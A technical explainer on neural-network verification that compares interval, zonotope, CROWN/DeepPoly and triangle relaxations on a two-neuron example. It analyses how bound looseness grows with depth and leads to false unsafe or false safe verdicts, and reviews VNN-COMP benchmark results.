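Slope 0 gives the exact value 0, slope 1/2 gives the zonotope's −1, and slope 1 gives −2. Here u equals |l|, so slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area and tie under the area rule. CROWN's published rule breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, the worst choice available on this network, which gives a range of [−2, 3].

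In a deeper network, the verifier also needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. It computes them by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron, starting with the first layer. Bounding a neuron in layer 10 takes about ten rounds of substitution, so the total computation grows with the square of the depth.

The verifier can save time by substituting back through fewer layers. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes an algorithm in which the number of layers to substitute through can be set separately for each layer. Setting it to zero everywhere gives plain interval arithmetic, and setting it to the maximum gives CROWN. A popular compromise, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for all hidden neurons and substitutes back only from the output. CROWN-IBP loses no tightness on the two-neuron network because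 the intervals for h1 and h2 are already exact.

### Why the upper bound stays at 3

Zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and the triangle programs all give an upper bound of 3, unless the solver also uses the unsafe threshold, as Ehlers's does. All of them use the chord as their upper line, which is the tightest straight upper bound on the ReLU over [l, u]. Any line that bounds the ReLU from above on this interval must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u. The chord equals those values at the endpoints, so every other valid line lies on or above it between them.

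The output layer adds a1 and a2 with positive weights, so this upper bound depends only on the upper lines. Neither the lower line's slope λ nor the triangle's second lower side affects it. As long as the ranges of h1 and h2 remain [−2, 2], a method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex region cannot get below 3. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier can get past it by narrowing the ranges, splitting the problem, or using constraints that involve several neurons at once.

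The lower slope does matter for an upper bound when some weights are negative. Suppose the output layer computed ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), which has a true range of [−2, 2]. The second neuron now gets its lower line, and the upper bound becomes

h1/2 + 1 − λh2.

With λ = 0, the expression has a maximum of 2, which is exact. With λ = 1, it becomes 1 − x1/2 + 3·x2/2, and its maximum is 3. Deep networks mix positive and negative weights in almost every layer, so a poor choice of lower slopes can loosen both the lower and upper output bounds. Some verifiers therefore optimise the slopes for each query.

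For functions of one variable, replacing the network with another that computes the same function often avoids the barrier. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation gives the exact range for every input interval. The same is true of DeepPoly but not of interval arithmetic. But no finite ReLU network that computes the two-variable function max(x1, x2) makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box, even though the function's exact range is easy to find: it runs from the larger of the two lower ends to the larger of the two upper ends.

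### What the methods cost

The table compares the four methods on a network with κ layers of n neurons each, where q is the number of generators in a zonotope.

| Method | What it keeps | What it drops | Solver | Growth in cost | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers per neuron | All dependence between neurons | No | κ·n² | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | Shared factors, plus one independent error per unstable neuron | The facts a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x | No | κ·n²·q, up to κ²·n³ | [−1, 3] |
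| DeepPoly, CROWN | One upper and one lower line per neuron | One of the triangle's two lower sides | No | κ²·n³ | [−2, 3] with slope 1, [0, 3] with slope 0 |
| Triangle linear programs, star sets | All three sides of every triangle | Dependence between the errors of different neurons | Yes | Up to 2κ·n programs with about κ·n variables each | [0, 3] |

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Zhang and colleagues derive the figure for CROWN by counting matrix products. Substituting all n neurons of a layer back through one earlier layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps. Layer k needs about k such products, so κ layers take on the order of κ²·n³ steps. A zonotope reaches the same order in the worst case but takes fewer steps when q stays small.

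Linear programs can also be solved in polynomial time, though Ehlers notes that the simplex algorithm, which is exponential in the worst case, is often faster in practice. Bounding every neuron is slow because it requires many programs, and they grow with depth, since the program for a late neuron contains the triangles of all the earlier ones. An interior-point solver that does not exploit the network's structure takes on the order of N³ steps per iteration for N variables, so bounding every neuron takes about (κ·n)⁴ steps, multiplied by the number of iterations per program. For five layers of 100 neurons, that is 2,500 times CROWN's κ²·n³, even with one iteration per program.

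The linear programs within one layer are independent, so a verifier can solve them in parallel. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years. To reduce computation, they also tried taking the hidden neurons' ranges from Wong and Kolter's backward pass and solving linear programs only for the output.

### Which bounds are tighter?

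The triangle programs are at least as tight as the other three methods if they also compute the ranges of the hidden neurons. At each ReLU, the triangle lies inside the interval method's box, the zonotope's parallelogram and the region between DeepPoly's two lines. A smaller region gives narrower ranges in the next layer, and narrower ranges give smaller triangles, so the advantage continues through the network. CROWN can be tighter if the triangles are built on loose interval ranges, because they may then be larger than the regions CROWN builds on its own, tighter ranges.

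DeepPoly with all its lower slopes set to 0 is at least as tight as interval arithmetic, and Baader and colleagues describe it as strictly more precise. Its region lies between a = 0 and the chord, which never exceeds u, so it fits inside the interval box. With slope 1, the region extends below zero, outside the box, and the two methods become incomparable, meaning that either can give the better bound. On the two-neuron network, slope 1 gives the better upper bound, 3 instead of 4, but intervals give the better lower bound, 0 instead of −2. Intervals and zonotopes are incomparable for the same reason.

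Zonotopes are also incomparable with DeepPoly and CROWN under the usual choice of slopes, meaning that neither is always tighter. For the same input range, their upper lines are identical. Their lower lines both pass through the origin but have different slopes, so each is higher on one side of zero. Which gives the better output bound depends on where the rest of the network places the neuron's input. DeepPoly and CROWN usually do better in experiments, but on the two-neuron network the zonotope's lower bound of −1 is tighter than CROWN's −2.

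Minimizing the area at each neuron is therefore only a rule of thumb. Xue and colleagues also point out that, for S-shaped activation functions, relaxations that fit each neuron more closely do not always give more precise results for the network.

When neither of two bounds is always tighter than the other, they can be intersected, as with intervals and zonotopes. Tang's algorithm intersects the interval bounds with the back-substituted ones at each layer, so the extra computation never loosens the result. On the two-neuron network, combining intervals with CROWN's default slopes gives [0, 3], the same range as the triangle programs, without a solver.

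## Why does the error grow from layer to layer?

The two-neuron network has a true maximum of 2, but the zonotope gives an upper bound of 3 because it lets the error factors e3 and e4 both equal 1 at once, which no input can produce. The zonotope describes each neuron correctly but loses the constraint that links them, |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such combinations of values "individually feasible but not jointly realizable". Constraints on several neurons at once can restore the link, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that the error can still be arbitrarily large if the verifier applies such constraints one layer at a time.

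### A neuron that only seems unstable

Suppose the network has a further neuron, z = ReLU(y − 2). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron is never active and z is always 0. The zonotope's range for y is [−1, 3], however, so the computed range of y − 2 is [−3, 1]. It includes both signs, and the verifier treats z as unstable. The ReLU formula gives λ = 1/4 and μ = 3/8, and the enclosure becomes

z = 0.125 + 0.25·x1 + 0.125·e3 + 0.125·e4 + 0.375·e5,

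which ranges over [−0.75, 1]. With the exact range of y − 2, which is [−2, 0], the verifier would have set z to 0 with no error.

This is false instability, where a neuron is stable in the real network but unstable in the computed ranges. The loose bound on y adds an error term, e5, to a neuron that needed none. Later layers can enlarge the error. If the next neuron is ReLU(3z − 1), its true input is always −1, but its computed input reaches 3·1 − 1 = 2. If two more neurons with the same weight and bias follow, their computed inputs reach 5 and 14, while every true output stays at 0. If the next neuron is ReLU(z − 1) instead, its computed input never exceeds 0, so the verifier proves it inactive and the error disappears.

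False instability also makes exact methods slower. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each ReLU a verifier can prove stable halves the worst-case number of cases to check. Many verifiers therefore spend extra time on the ranges of hidden neurons. The program in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) first computes every range with interval arithmetic, then runs CROWN's back-substitution only for the neurons that these ranges don't prove stable.

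### How a layer passes on error

For each neuron j, let d_j be the sum of the absolute weights of the error factors in its row of the zonotope, leaving out the factors that stand for inputs. For a neuron i in the next layer with weights w_ij,

d_i ≤ λ_i · (|w_i1|·d_1 + |w_i2|·d_2 + …) + μ_i.

The weights multiply the existing error, the slope λ_i scales the result, and an unstable neuron adds its own error μ_i. An active neuron (λ = 1, μ = 0) passes the error on unchanged, while an inactive one (λ = μ = 0) removes it. The formula is an inequality because contributions from the same error factor can have opposite signs and cancel.

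In the example, the first two neurons each have d = 1/2. Their sum y has d = 1, and z has d = (1/4)·1 + 3/8 = 5/8.

Inherited error also increases the new error μ that a neuron adds, because it widens the neuron's range [l, u]. μ equals half of 1/(1/u + 1/|l|), so it increases whenever either end of the range moves outwards.

Applying the recursion through the whole network gives a bound that Tang proved for relaxations with parallel upper and lower lines. Each unstable neuron contributes its width 2μ times the absolute value of its total weight on the output, and neither end of the output range can be wrong by more than the sum of these contributions. For z, the sum is 2 · 5/8 = 1.25, and the actual errors are 1 at the upper end and 0.75 at the lower end.

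Intervals lose dependencies even without ReLUs. In a two-layer linear network, an input box of half-width ε gives exact output half-widths of |W2·W1|·ε, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. Interval arithmetic gives |W2|·|W1|·ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain that taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms with opposite signs from cancelling. Zonotope propagation multiplies before taking absolute values, so its error comes only from unstable neurons and any order reduction.

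### Larger input sets

A larger input set widens every range, which increases the error of neurons that are already unstable and makes others unstable. The two-neuron network shows both effects. If its input box is centred at (0, 0) with half-width r, the upper bound is 3r and the true maximum is 2r, so the error is r.

With the centre moved to (0.5, 0), both h1 and h2 range over [0.5 − 2r, 0.5 + 2r]. Both neurons are active up to r = 0.25, so the zonotope is exact. Beyond that threshold, the upper bound is 0.75 + 3r and the true maximum is 1 + 2r, so the error grows linearly as r − 0.25. In a larger network, each neuron has its own threshold.

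In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) use the share of unstable neurons to indicate how loose a relaxation is. The image classifiers they trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation made more errors than classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to cause mistakes. The gap widened as the permitted input change grew.

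### Depth and weight size

Whether error grows with depth depends on the network's width and weights. Tang studied networks with d neurons in every layer, no biases, and all weights equal to 1/d^p. Every neuron after the first hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs and is always active, so ReLUs introduce error only in the first layer. Each later layer multiplies that error by d · 1/d^p = d^(1−p), so it vanishes with depth if p is greater than 1 and can grow without limit if p is less than 1. With 100 neurons per layer and p = 1/2, every weight is only 0.1, but the error grows tenfold per layer.

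In this special case, the true outputs grow by the same factor, so the relative error stays constant. A deep network may therefore have a large absolute error just because its outputs are large.

Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring tightness, the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. For a two-layer linear network with random weights centred on zero, they prove that tightness falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons between the layers. With 500 neurons it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times as wide as necessary. Tightness falls exponentially as the number of layers grows. Their measurements on untrained ReLU networks show the same pattern.

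Tang proved that back-substitution all the way to the input can give an arbitrarily worse bound than stopping at a later layer and using that layer's intervals. The intervals account for ReLU outputs never being negative, whereas a sloped lower line in the first layer can go below zero, and later weights can magnify that error.

### Bounds on the worst-case error

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Cost of Relaxation* how far the triangle relaxation can depart from the real network at a single input. (They call such relaxations "complete, but unsound", which reverses the usual terms.) The real network has one output for each input, but the relaxation allows a range, because each neuron's output can lie anywhere from its exact value to the chord.

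The combinations in which every neuron is either exact or on its chord form a lattice, an ordered structure with the original network at the bottom. At the top, every ReLU is replaced by its chord, so the whole network is a single linear function. For the two-neuron network at the input (1, 0), each ReLU outputs 1 if exact and 1.5 on the chord, so the four combinations give y = 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.

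The paper's first theorem, that at a fixed input the optimum of any linear objective is one of these combinations, is true with one hidden layer but not in general. For example, suppose a deeper network outputs y − 2·ReLU(y − 2.25). At the input (1, 0), the combinations give at most 2, but the relaxation also allows y = 2.25, which gives 2.25. The paper's error bounds do not depend on this theorem.

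Those bounds concern the distance between the original network and the fully relaxed one at the top of the lattice:

- **Lower bound.** If the input set contains the origin, the largest distance is at least the distance at the origin.
- **Upper bound.** If all outputs are non-negative, the distance is at most the largest upper end that interval arithmetic gives for any output.

On the two-neuron network, the fully relaxed output is x1 + 2. At the origin it is 2 and the real output is 0, so the largest distance between the two outputs is at least 2. The upper bound on this distance is 4, and its true value is 2. The error in the verifier's upper bound on the output is only 1, because the relaxation is furthest from the network at the origin but has its highest output at x1 = 1. A large distance at one input therefore need not cause an equally large error in the output range.

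The lower bound contains a product of the weight matrices, with each neuron's weights scaled by its slope u/(u − l). Papamichail and colleagues conclude that the error grows exponentially with depth when every entry of every scaled matrix has an absolute value of at least 1. Since the slopes never exceed 1, every weight must also have an absolute value of at least 1. This condition does not guarantee exponential growth, because entries with opposite signs can cancel in the product. It is also not necessary, as Tang's example with weights of 0.1 shows.

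The paper's depth experiment used 30 random networks with 1 to 30 hidden layers, each with 2 to 100 neurons. Weights and biases were drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and the relaxation covered inputs within 0.025 of the origin. The average distance grew exponentially with depth. It also rose roughly linearly as a share of the interval bound, so the growing size of the outputs does not explain all of the increase. However, the paper describes sampling the test inputs from the cube [−1, 1]^100. Most of these inputs lie far outside the region where the chords are valid, which makes the measured distances hard to interpret.

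To measure the effect of radius, they trained a digit classifier on MNIST with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, and a clothing classifier on Fashion MNIST with layers of 64 and 32. They picked one image per class and sampled 10,000 inputs around it at each radius from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The average distance grew linearly with the radius, though this is an experimental finding that no theorem supports.

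They also counted how often the fully relaxed network predicted a different class from the original. The share jumped once the radius passed a threshold, which varied between classes, and approached 100% at radii of 0.5 and above. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 can turn a black or white pixel grey. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks at radii of 0.1 and 0.3.

### Do trained networks come near the worst case?

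Typical weights are far from meeting the condition for exponential growth. Papamichail and colleagues initialised their own classifiers with the Glorot method, which gives weights a standard deviation of about 0.05 in a layer with 784 inputs and 32 outputs. Training is very unlikely to push all of them above 1. In the random networks, by contrast, the absolute values of the weights for a neuron with 50 inputs add up to about 25.

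Interval bounds can still be extremely loose on trained networks. Mao and colleagues measured their tightness on a small image classifier trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs. PGD trains on adversarial examples, IBP trains on the interval bounds, and SABR trains on interval bounds for a small part of the input region.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy on unchanged images |
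|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

The intervals were about a thousand times too wide after PGD training at the smaller radius. After IBP training they were nearly exact, but the network was much less accurate. Among IBP-trained networks, tightness fell as the number of layers rose to seven, then increased in deeper networks.

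These figures do not carry over to zonotopes. Mao and colleagues measured tightness for a vanishingly small box around each image, where no neuron is unstable. All the looseness in the table therefore comes from dependencies that intervals lose in the affine layers, which a zonotope would preserve exactly. Mao and colleagues also report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable at the radii researchers usually test, so a zonotope has few sources of error there, although a few unstable neurons with large weights can still matter. Neither these measurements nor Papamichail and colleagues' experiments show how a zonotope's error grows with depth in trained networks.

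Training can also target the sources of error directly. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalised wide neuron ranges, unstable neurons and loose relaxations when training networks to stand in for complicated functions in optimisation problems. The penalties cut the time an exact solver took to optimise over these networks by up to four orders of magnitude, with similar accuracy.

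## When does a loose bound become a false unsafe verdict, and how is it caught?

Outputs of 2.6 or more are unsafe, and the zonotope's upper bound for the two-neuron network is 3. The zonotope's output range therefore overlaps the unsafe set, and the correct verdict from it is *unknown*. If a program or a person records a violation instead, that is a false unsafe verdict, because the network's true maximum is 2.

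Looser bounds make overlaps more common, but something else has to turn "not proved safe" into "unsafe".

### From "not proved" to "violated"

A loose bound can become a false unsafe verdict when the verifier has only two possible outputs. In their work on the order in which branch and bound visits subproblems, Zhang and colleagues define a verifier as a tool that returns either true, or false with a counterexample. An exact verifier can meet this definition, but one that relies on a single enclosure can't, because an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe set neither proves safety nor provides a counterexample. If the verifier returns false anyway, it may raise what they call a false alarm.

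Even when a tool can return *unknown*, its users may read that as *unsafe*. In the results that Tran and colleagues report for their toolbox NNV, that reading would usually have been wrong. On the ACAS Xu property that NNV's zonotope method proved for only 2 of 45 networks, exact methods found 42 safe. So 40 of the 43 networks that the zonotopes left undecided were safe, as were 13 of the 16 that the star sets left undecided.

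Confusing labels can also make a safe network look unsafe. Many solvers answer *sat* or *unsat*, for satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In VNN-COMP, a specification describes a counterexample, so *sat* means that the network violates the property and *unsat* means that the property holds. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels the other way round, so SAT means that the network satisfies the property. The NNV paper defines SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe in its text, but its results table lists the safe networks under UNSAT. A reader who trusted the text would wrongly conclude that 42 ACAS Xu networks violate the property.

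False unsafe verdicts are most convincing when they come with an apparent counterexample. When a bound crosses the threshold, some point of the enclosure lies in the unsafe set, and the verifier can often return a corresponding input. Unless someone runs the network on that input, it is easy to mistake the point for evidence that the network is unsafe.

### Running the candidate

Koller and colleagues read such an input directly from the zonotope. For an unsafe half-space a·y ≤ b, they look for the zonotope point that lies deepest inside it. Each factor ei should take the sign that lowers a·y, which means

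ei = −sign(a·gi),

where gi is the factor's generator at the output. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign, which would select the point furthest from the unsafe set.) The factors that describe the input set then give the candidate input.

For the two-neuron network, the output zonotope is y = 1 + x1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4. It reaches its maximum of 3 when x1, e3 and e4 all equal 1. The weight of x2 is zero, so the formula sets x2 to 0, and the candidate counterexample is (1, 0). A single run of the real network on this input gives h1 = h2 = 1 and an output of 2, which is below 2.6, so the counterexample is spurious.

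One failed candidate does not prove that the network is safe. In this zonotope, every input with x1 ≥ 0.6 has some choice of e3 and e4 that brings the output to 2.6 or more, and the test ruled out only one of those inputs.

A candidate can also fail when the network really is unsafe. Suppose the output layer computes ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) instead, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The zonotope becomes

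y = x2 + 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4,

with a maximum of 2. Now x1 has cancelled, so the candidate is (0, 1), where the real output is only 1. But the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is unsafe. The zonotope's upper bound was exact in this case, and the verifier still picked the wrong input.

The size of the overlap doesn't reliably show whether a candidate counterexample is real either. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a small network whose output must never fall below −2.5. On the full input set, the computed bound violates this requirement by 2.1, but the candidate is spurious. After two rounds of splitting, the bound for one subproblem violates it by only 1.4 and yields a real counterexample. The network is therefore unsafe, and accepting the first candidate would have given the correct verdict based on a spurious counterexample. Their term "false alarm" includes such cases, so it is broader than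 "false unsafe verdict".

### Finding a real violation

To justify an unsafe verdict, a verifier must show that the network can reach at least one unsafe output, most directly by finding an input that produces one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the output changes with each input value and takes one step in the direction that most pushes the output toward the unsafe region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the point back into the input set whenever it leaves.

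These searches are fast enough to run before any set propagation. The verifier PyRAT starts with random points and adversarial attacks (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). Kaulen and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2025, NNV also searched for counterexamples first. If it found none, it moved on to reachability analysis with progressively tighter methods.

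Candidates from the zonotope can be more effective than FGSM, a simple gradient attack. Koller and colleagues compared the two inside their verifier CORA, on 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers from the safeNLP benchmark. Within 50 iterations, CORA falsified 647 queries with zonotope candidates and 257 with FGSM. (The paper reports this as 60.3% more, but it is about 150% more; FGSM falsified 60.3% fewer.) CORA split the input set as it ran, so both methods had many attempts on smaller and smaller regions.

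However, FGSM is a weak baseline. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches with PGD, falsified 662 safeNLP queries, as many as any other tool and 23 more than CORA. The zonotope candidates are still attractive because they need no gradient and the verifier has already computed the generators, but a comparison with FGSM can't show that they beat a multi-step attack.

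A verifier can also prove a violation with an enclosure, if the enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set. Every input in the region is then a counterexample. For example, if outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe in the original two-neuron network, every input in the small box with x1 in [0.9, 1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1] is a counterexample. Both neurons are active there, so the zonotope gives the exact range [1.8, 2], which is entirely unsafe. PyRAT then picks an input from the box and returns it as the counterexample. Loose bounds can't cause a false unsafe verdict here, because a larger enclosure is less likely to fit inside the unsafe set. The method seldom works on the full input set, which usually contains some safe inputs, but it can work on the smaller regions that splitting produces.

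### Under-approximation

The remaining method is to compute an under-approximation, a set that contains only reachable outputs. If any part of the under-approximation lies in the unsafe set, the network is unsafe. Liang and colleagues built the verifier UR4NNV on this idea to avoid what they call the "unknown dilemma", where a verifier can't tell whether the network or the approximation error caused an overlap with the unsafe set.

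UR4NNV stores a polytope, a shape with flat sides, as a list of its corners. An affine layer moves the corners exactly. At a ReLU, a neuron's value may be positive at some corners and negative at others. The algorithm then picks one sign at random, keeps the corners with that sign, and replaces each other corner with a point on a line from it to a kept corner where the neuron's value is zero. These new points lie inside the original polytope because it is convex, so the smaller polytope contains only reachable values. The ReLU is also linear on all of it. Other rounds make different random choices and so explore other parts of the output set.

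For the two-neuron network, the polytope before the ReLUs is the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Keeping the positive side for both neurons can leave the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose outputs run from 0 to 2. This proves a violation if the unsafe outputs begin at 1.5, but if they begin at 2.6, the algorithm will never find one.

When UR4NNV finds no violation, it tests a random sample of inputs. If these are also safe, it reports that the property holds with a "confidence level", which is the share of sampled outputs that fall inside the convex hull of all the polytopes it has computed. This level measures how much of the output set the rounds have covered, not the probability that the network is safe. A small unsafe region that both the polytopes and the sample miss would not lower it.

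### What tools and competitions require

When Tran and colleagues' tool NNV uses an over-approximate method, its safety checker can return only "safe" or "uncertain", so an overlap with the unsafe region is not enough for an "unsafe" verdict. If the result is uncertain, NNV simulates the system to look for a violation, using 1,000 random inputs in the cruise-control example. It returns "unsafe" only if a simulation violates the property, and otherwise returns "unknown". PyRAT can return "true", "false", "unknown" or "timeout", and "false" always comes with a counterexample.

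VNN-COMP's scoring also discourages false unsafe verdicts. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so guessing "violated" after an inconclusive analysis would raise a tool's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses were right. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they use the submitted counterexamples to settle disagreements. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers ignored any output values that the tools submitted and ran the network themselves on the submitted input. A counterexample would fail this check if it relied on an output that the enclosure contains but the network can't produce.

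Rounding complicates the check because programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* explains that this could make a safe network count as unsafe. For example, if the unsafe outputs of the two-neuron network began at 2.00005, the network would be safe, because its maximum output over the input set is 2. But the input (1.0001, 0), just outside that set, would give an unsafe output of 2.0002.

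The 2026 rules require the submitted input to lie exactly within the input set, but they let the output miss the unsafe set by up to 0.0001. In this example, a tool that submitted (1, 0) would earn full points for a false unsafe verdict. To limit the harm, the organisers do not count such a result against a tool that reports that the property holds.

The results for Agate, an early-stage verifier, show why an unsafe verdict needs a valid counterexample. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, and its developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties, while other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 queries. Most of Agate's unsafe verdicts there were therefore probably correct, but it had no valid counterexamples to support them.

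At least nine of Agate's other verdicts reported violations of properties that hold. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 properties in a benchmark of networks for computer systems, where Agate had one penalty. It also proved 62 of 69 properties in a power-grid benchmark, where Agate had 15 penalties, at most seven of which could be for the unproved properties.

### False safe verdicts

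A verifier can also report that an unsafe network is safe, if rounding errors or programming mistakes make the computed set too small. Loose bounds alone never cause this. Like DeepZ, PyRAT rounds each bound outwards so that rounding errors can't make the set too small. Lemesle and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only on a CPU, because PyRAT can't change the rounding mode on a GPU.

False safe verdicts are harder to detect, because a "safe" verdict on its own includes no input that others can run through the network to check it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

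SoundnessBench tests for this error with networks that have known, hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues chose random points near the edge of the permitted input range and trained each network to misclassify them by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 small networks. Because strong attacks can miss real violations, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

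The benchmark exposed false safe verdicts from three of the four verifiers tested:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** gave wrong answers on some networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image. Both use a library that assumed the patches never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.
- **Marabou's 2023 version** gave false safe verdicts on a tanh network and on both vision transformers. Its authors suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

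The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no such errors, though it did not support the vision transformers. The pooling bug also shows that verifiers can agree and still be wrong, since two tools that share a library can make the same mistake. VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of SoundnessBench, on which NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. The scores don't show whether these were for false safe verdicts or invalid counterexamples.

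A verifier can look for such bugs in its own output. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. Any result outside them reveals a bug, though the check can miss a bug if no sample reaches the affected region. A proof that a separate program can check would be a stronger safeguard, and the VNN-COMP organisers name this as a longer-term goal for *unsat* answers.

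### Which error costs more?

In a collision-avoidance system, a missed violation could lead to a wrong advisory in flight, whereas a false alarm usually wastes engineers' time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. It is therefore reasonable to withhold approval from a safety-critical network until someone has proved it safe. Approval can be withheld on an *unknown* verdict, without claiming that the network is unsafe.

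A falsified property comes with an input that engineers can study and use to test a repair, whereas an unknown one needs tighter bounds or a longer search. A team that treats an unknown result as a proven fault may retrain a network that was already safe, and training for tighter bounds can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

VNN-COMP penalises false safe and false unsafe verdicts equally, although missing a real violation is usually more dangerous in practice. False unsafe verdicts are much easier to prevent, since a verifier can run the network on its proposed counterexample before reporting a violation.

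## How many safe properties do loose bounds leave unproved?

Running each candidate counterexample through the network prevents false unsafe verdicts, but it doesn't help prove a safe property when the bounds are too loose. To count such properties, we need queries that a more precise method has already settled, so that we know which are safe. We can then measure the effect of loose bounds as the share of safe queries that the looser method leaves undecided.

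### ACAS Xu with a single enclosure

The clearest example is Tran and colleagues' 2020 test of NNV's methods on two properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 covers another aircraft approaching from almost directly ahead, and property 4 covers one that is ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the drone. For each property, exact methods showed that 42 networks are safe and 3 are unsafe. The times below are totals for all 45 networks.

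| Method | Property 3: proved | Safe but unproved | Time | Property 4: proved | Safe but unproved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 95% | 3 s | 1 | 98% | 5 s |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | 10 | 76% | 72 s | 0 | 100% | 7 s |
| Approximate star sets | 29 | 31% | 52 s | 32 | 24% | 19 s |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 0% | 1,371 s | 42 | 0% | 470 s |

The paper's text and table use SAT and UNSAT in opposite senses, and they also differ on the results for the DeepPoly-style method (the paper's "abstract domain"). The number of proofs on property 3 is 19 in the text and 10 in the table. The table's figure is more plausible because 10 proofs and the 35 networks listed as unknown add up to 45. If 19 were correct, the method would have left 55% of the safe networks unproved instead of 76%.

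These shares don't carry over to other kinds of query. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and Tran and colleagues note that zonotopes are usually the better choice only for very small input sets, such as those in robustness queries.

Even on these networks, a verifier with crude bounds could settle every query by splitting the input set. ReluVal, which combines a form of interval arithmetic with splitting, took 416 seconds on property 3 and 27 seconds on property 4. The approximate star sets were 8 seconds faster on property 4 but left 13 networks undecided.

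### The same networks with splitting

Verifiers based on zonotopes can now prove almost every safe ACAS Xu query. Koller and colleagues ran CORA, which splits the input set and discards parts it has proved safe, on the 186 ACAS Xu queries of VNN-COMP 2024. It proved 138 and falsified 47, or 99.5% of the total. The competition's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 139 and falsified 47, so CORA left one safe query unproved.

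Unlike the 90 queries from 2020, the competition's queries check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Plain zonotopes had proved 3 of the 84 safe queries in the 2020 experiment. If properties 3 and 4 are identical in the two sets, CORA proved at least 83 of those 84.

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues gave verifiers about two minutes per query, and three verifiers solved all 186 queries. CORA missed two proofs and one counterexample.

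CORA's results on other benchmarks from 2024 were more mixed. Both CORA and α,β-CROWN solved every query about aircraft maintenance, an aircraft taxiing controller and a family of two-input test networks. Gaps remained on three other benchmarks, which the table shows beside the ACAS Xu result.

| Benchmark | Queries | CORA: proved / falsified | α,β-CROWN: proved / falsified | Safe queries CORA left unproved |
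|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 138 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 1 |
| metaroom (objects seen by a moving camera) | 100 | 90 / 7 | 91 / 7 | at least 1 |
| cora (image classifiers) | 180 | 18 / 128 | 24 / 134 | at least 6 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 311 / 652 | 421 / 659 | 110 |

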